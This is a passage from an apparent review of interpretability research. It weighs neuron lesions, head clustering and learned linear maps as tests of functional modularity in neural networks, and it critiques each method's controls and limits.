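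The groups are far from dividing the network cleanly. Two tasks in the same domain shared about 23% of their top neurons and two tasks in different domains shared about 6%, compared with about 0.1% for two random sets of this size. The damage also becomes less selective when more neurons are lesioned. In Qwen2.5-32B, lesioning the top 5% instead of the top 0.1% raised the drop within domains from 18 to 43 points and the drop across domains from 2 to 17. These results would fit each domain having a small core of selective neurons, surrounded by neurons that serve many kinds of task.

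The researchers also checked whether the pattern came from the wording of the tasks. Problems about physics mention objects, and problems about social life mention people, so a model might use different neurons for the two without reasoning differently. When they grouped the tasks by neuron overlap, the groups matched the four domains with a score of 0.78, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Grouping the tasks by the similarity of their prompts gave at most 0.39. In GPT-2, which does well on the language tasks and badly on the rest, neuron overlap separated language from the other domains but not the three kinds of reasoning from each other.

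These checks don't control for the type of answer. The scores come from the last position before the answer, and the answers to arithmetic tasks are all numbers, so some of the shared neurons may help output a number rather than calculate it.

### Parts that can do a job alone

The opposite of lesioning a part is keeping it and removing everything else, which tests whether the part is enough by itself. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, used this test on individual weights, much as Csordás et al. had.

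The researchers trained networks with three hidden layers of 300 ReLU neurons to do five calculations at once on pairs of binary numbers: a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b). Training included an L1 penalty on the weights. To find the weights for a calculation, they set each weight to zero in turn and measured how much that calculation's output changed. They then kept the quarter of the weights in each matrix that changed the output most and set the rest to zero.

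With a moderately strong penalty, the network with only the weights kept for a calculation was nearly as accurate on it as the full network, and less accurate on the other calculations. But part of this selectivity follows from the design. Each calculation has its own outputs, so a weight that feeds the outputs for a² has no effect on the outputs for a + b. The mask for a + b therefore removes that weight, and the network can no longer compute a², whatever its hidden neurons contain.

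The hidden layers give better evidence. Shi and colleagues scored how concentrated each selected weight's effect was on a single calculation. In the last matrix between hidden layers, the median score rose from 0.277 without a penalty to 0.883 with the stronger penalty. Weights in the first matrix remained much less specialized. Damaging those early weights would probably harm several calculations, so the network as a whole might do badly on a test of selective damage even though each calculation has a part of the network that is sufficient to perform it.

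The researchers also computed a(a + b) by feeding the addition part's output, together with a, into the multiplication part. With the two strongest penalties they report for this test, the assembled version did as well as or better than the full network. This confirms that the parts work alone, but it doesn't show that they were separate in the original network. The full network also gives sums and products on separate outputs, so someone could compute a(a + b) by feeding its sum back in with a, without dividing the network.

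The researchers chose weights one at a time by each weight's effect on the output, then tested the chosen weights together by measuring accuracy. The test is therefore more than a repeat of the selection, but using a new task, as in Han and colleagues' study, is a stronger safeguard.

### Attention heads that act together

Function-first methods find only the functions that someone thought to test. Clustering doesn't require choosing functions in advance, so it makes sense to use it to find candidate groups and then test them with lesions. In *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, Xu (2026) tried this on attention heads, the components of a transformer that determine which earlier tokens each token draws information from.

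For each of 2,000 examples, Xu recorded each head's largest attention weight on any token and marked the head as "on" if this was above the head's median. Xu then used a statistical model to estimate how strongly each head's state depended on each other head's state, with the remaining heads held fixed, and grouped the heads by these strengths using spectral clustering, the algorithm that Filan's and Hod's teams used. For each model and type of text, Xu picked one cluster, set its heads' outputs to zero and compared the damage with that from zeroing five random sets of the same size.

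A higher loss means worse predictions, so removing a group of heads that the model depends on should raise the loss more than removing random heads does.

| Model and text | Heads removed | Change in loss | Change with random heads | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B, artificial | 5 | +1.85 | +0.60 | pass |
| Pythia 1B, artificial | 25 | +2.69 | +1.47 | weak pass |
| OLMo 1B, natural | 10 | +1.44 | −0.12 | pass |
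| Pythia 1B, natural | 9 | +0.05 | −0.24 | pass |
| OLMoE, natural | 22 | −0.65 | −0.08 | fail |

The clearest pass is OLMo on natural text, where accuracy fell from 27.8% to 10.4%. Pythia's loss hardly changed on natural text, but its accuracy fell from 27.9% to 21.1%, and Xu counts this as a pass. The passes on artificial text are weaker evidence, because OLMo got only 1% of those examples right even before the lesion.

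The failure occurred in OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its 64 "expert" subnetworks in every layer. On natural text, clustering the heads over all the examples together found nothing that matched known types of head. Xu then divided the examples into four sets by the experts they used and clustered the heads separately for each set. In one set, the match with known types scored 0.191. Random divisions averaged 0.085 and none of the ten scored as high, so the structure was real by the usual statistical standards.

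But removing 22 heads from the cluster improved the model's predictions. The loss fell by 0.65 on the examples where Xu had found the cluster and by 1.25 on the others. If the cluster were a circuit specific to the examples where it was found, removing its heads should have raised the loss on those examples and changed it little elsewhere. Xu suggests that these heads mostly add noise. They do act together, but clustering alone would not have shown that the model predicts better without them.

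Xu used the same 2,000 examples for clustering and for lesions. The circularity is limited because the clustering used only attention weights, not the loss, so it couldn't favour heads whose removal happened to do damage on those examples. The random heads were also tested on the same examples. New text would still have been a better test, and five random sets are few. Xu points out that one result, 36 standard deviations above the random sets, is so large largely because those five sets varied so little. On natural text, the random heads also appear to come from the whole model, although OLMo's cluster lies entirely in the first two layers. Hod and colleagues always matched their controls by layer.

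Apart from the comparison within OLMoE, the lesions measure importance and don't check which abilities are spared. Xu reports that, during training, some heads mattered to the model well before they had a recognizable attention pattern, while removing others that had a sharp pattern did no more damage than removing random heads. The coherence tests similarly leave open whether a cluster that responds coherently does anything useful.

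### When no neuron belongs to one function

All these tests assume that a function has its own neurons, weights or heads. But a single neuron can take part in several functions at once, which neuroscientists call mixed selectivity.

Suppose a network has two inputs, u and v, and two hidden neurons that compute h1 = u + v and h2 = u − v. Its outputs are y1 = h1 + h2 = 2u and y2 = h1 − h2 = 2v. The two functions are separate, because y1 depends only on u and y2 only on v. But setting h1 to zero changes the outputs to u − v and v − u, and setting h2 to zero changes both to u + v, so lesioning either neuron damages both functions.

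Lesioning a combination of the neurons can damage one function and spare the other. The average of h1 and h2 is always u. Subtracting this average from both neurons leaves h1 = v and h2 = −v, so y1 becomes 0 and y2 is still 2v. Setting both neurons to their average makes y2 0 and leaves y1 unchanged. Each function depends on a different direction in the layer's activity, and each direction involves both neurons. A set of such directions spans a subspace.

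In this example, turning the axes by 45 degrees puts each function on its own axis. A rotation isn't always enough. If h1 = u and h2 = u + v, then changing u moves the activity diagonally and changing v moves it along the h2 axis. These directions are 45 degrees apart, and rotations preserve angles, so putting them on separate axes takes a general linear map, which can also stretch and shear.

Saha and colleagues built these three levels into a test. At the first level, a part must be a set of neurons. At the second, it can be a set of axes after any rotation. At the third, it can be a set of axes after any reversible linear map that keeps the distortion of distances within a limit. Each level includes the one before it, so a network that passes at the first should also pass at the other two.

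The researchers trained recurrent networks of 256 neurons on 11 simple tasks and focused on two that have little in common. In one, the network must point in the opposite direction from a stimulus, and in the other, it must report the stronger of two stimuli. Some networks used softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU, and others used tanh, which squeezes its input into the range from −1 to 1. In the softplus networks, 74% of the neurons had activity that varied mainly in one of the two tasks, compared with 30% in the tanh networks.

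The researchers trained the rotation and the general map so that one part of the transformed activity was enough to produce the answers to one task, and another part was enough for the other task. To lesion a part, at every time step they applied the map, set that part to zero, reversed the map and let the network continue. The table shows the double dissociation index.

| Kind of part | Softplus networks | Tanh networks |
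|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Axes after a rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Axes after a general linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the tanh networks, lesioning neurons found no separation at all, and a learned search for better groups of neurons reached only 0.08. The same networks had a clear double dissociation after a rotation, and a stronger one after a general map. (The general map should never do worse than a rotation, so the drop from 0.73 to 0.70 suggests that training didn't always find the best map.)

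In the motion and colour networks, which also used tanh, neither neuron groups nor rotations separated the two decisions at any part size the researchers tried. But a general map gave an index of 0.28 with just 15 dimensions for each decision.

These networks also show that a part can carry information without the network's accuracy depending on that part. The single direction that best predicted the strength of the motion evidence explained 77% of its variance, and the best direction for colour explained 76%. Removing either one changed accuracy by less than half a point.

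The evidence from larger models is weaker. Saha and colleagues report that image models separate an image's content from its style, and that language models separate grammar from meaning. They tested this by retrieval, although the abstract describes the results as coming from ablation. They looked up an image's nearest neighbours in the style part and checked how many shared its style. Retrieval can show that the information is separable, but not that the model depends on each part for one function. The researchers name behavioural tests as the next step.

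### Whether a trained map can invent a separation

A general linear map of 256 dimensions has 65,536 adjustable numbers, so training them to make two parts serve two tasks may seem certain to succeed for any network.

The lesions answer part of this objection. Training rewards each part for containing enough information about its own task, but the index measures how much removing the part damages the network's own answers. Saha and colleagues measured it on 500 held-out trials per task, so a map that merely fitted the training data would score badly. But the index isn't fully independent of training, because they saved the version of the map that scored best on a rough estimate of selective damage during training. The held-out trials guard against choosing a map that scored well by luck, but training still favored maps of this kind.

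The team also tested maps that had the same freedom but lacked information about the tasks. For each of ten motion and colour networks, it drew 100 random maps that stretched the activity exactly as much as the learned map did. It also trained new maps after shuffling the correct answers among the trials.

| Map | Average index |
|---|---|
| Trained on the real answers | 0.261 |
| Random, with the same stretching | 0.0009 |
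| Trained on shuffled answers | 0.010 |

None of the control maps reached the index of the learned map for the same network. The shuffling control is less informative than it looks, because shuffled answers follow no rule, so no part of the network could produce them on new trials. This control rules out overfitting, but it doesn't show that the method would fail to separate two real tasks that the network computes together.

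Overlapping tasks are a better control for that. The researchers compared choosing the stronger stimulus with making the same choice after a delay, and with making it while ignoring a second source of stimuli. Even with the most favourable settings, the index was at most about 0.05 in the softplus networks and practically zero in the tanh networks, so the kind of map that separated the unrelated tasks could not separate these.

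If two tasks depend on directions that don't overlap, some linear map will separate them, however tangled the neurons are. A high index after a general map therefore shows only that the network doesn't rely on the same directions for both tasks. It doesn't show that the network contains a module with few connections to the rest, like a function in a computer program. The method also requires someone to name both tasks beforehand, so it can't reveal a function that nobody suspected.

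### What follows for clusters of neurons

Because every cluster in a weight graph is a set of neurons, clustering can miss separate functions. The two-neuron network above computes two independent functions, but its graph has no useful clusters. All eight of its connections have a weight of size 1. The best division into two clusters has an n-cut of 1.0, which means that half of each cluster's connection strength leads out of it, and several different divisions tie for that score.

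A failed cluster test is weak evidence that a network lacks separate functions. If removing a cluster from an image classifier does no more damage than removing random neurons, the network may have no separate functions, the clustering algorithm may have chosen the wrong neurons, or the functions may lie along directions that don't correspond to any set of neurons.

How often the last explanation applies probably depends on the network. The softplus results suggest that it matters less with activation functions like the ReLU, which Hod and colleagues' classifiers used. But Saha and colleagues examined VGG-16 and ResNet18, designs that Hod's team had lesioned. When the parts were groups of neurons in VGG-16, an image's nearest neighbours in the style part shared its style about twice as often as its nearest neighbours in the content part. After a general linear map, they did so 11 times as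 often. In ResNet18, the ratio was close to 1 either way. Both networks use the ReLU, so the activation function alone doesn't determine whether a network's separate functions line up with its neurons. These ratios come from retrieval, so they don't show which parts the networks need.

The results don't show that weight clusters have separate functions either. None of the four 2026 studies compares its groups with a partition of the weight graph. Xu comes closest by lesioning clusters, but those clusters are based on activity, not weights. A partition also puts every neuron in exactly one cluster, whereas Han and colleagues' 46 groups overlap and together cover at most 4.6% of a model's neurons.

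For each task, a researcher could count how many of the top neurons fall into the same weight cluster, and compare this with random sets of neurons from the same layers. The layers would have to match because most of Han and colleagues' neurons lie in the middle and late layers, so any clusters that roughly followed the layers would otherwise seem to match the functions. In a transformer, the edge between two neurons used for clustering could depend on how closely one neuron's output direction matches the other's input direction.
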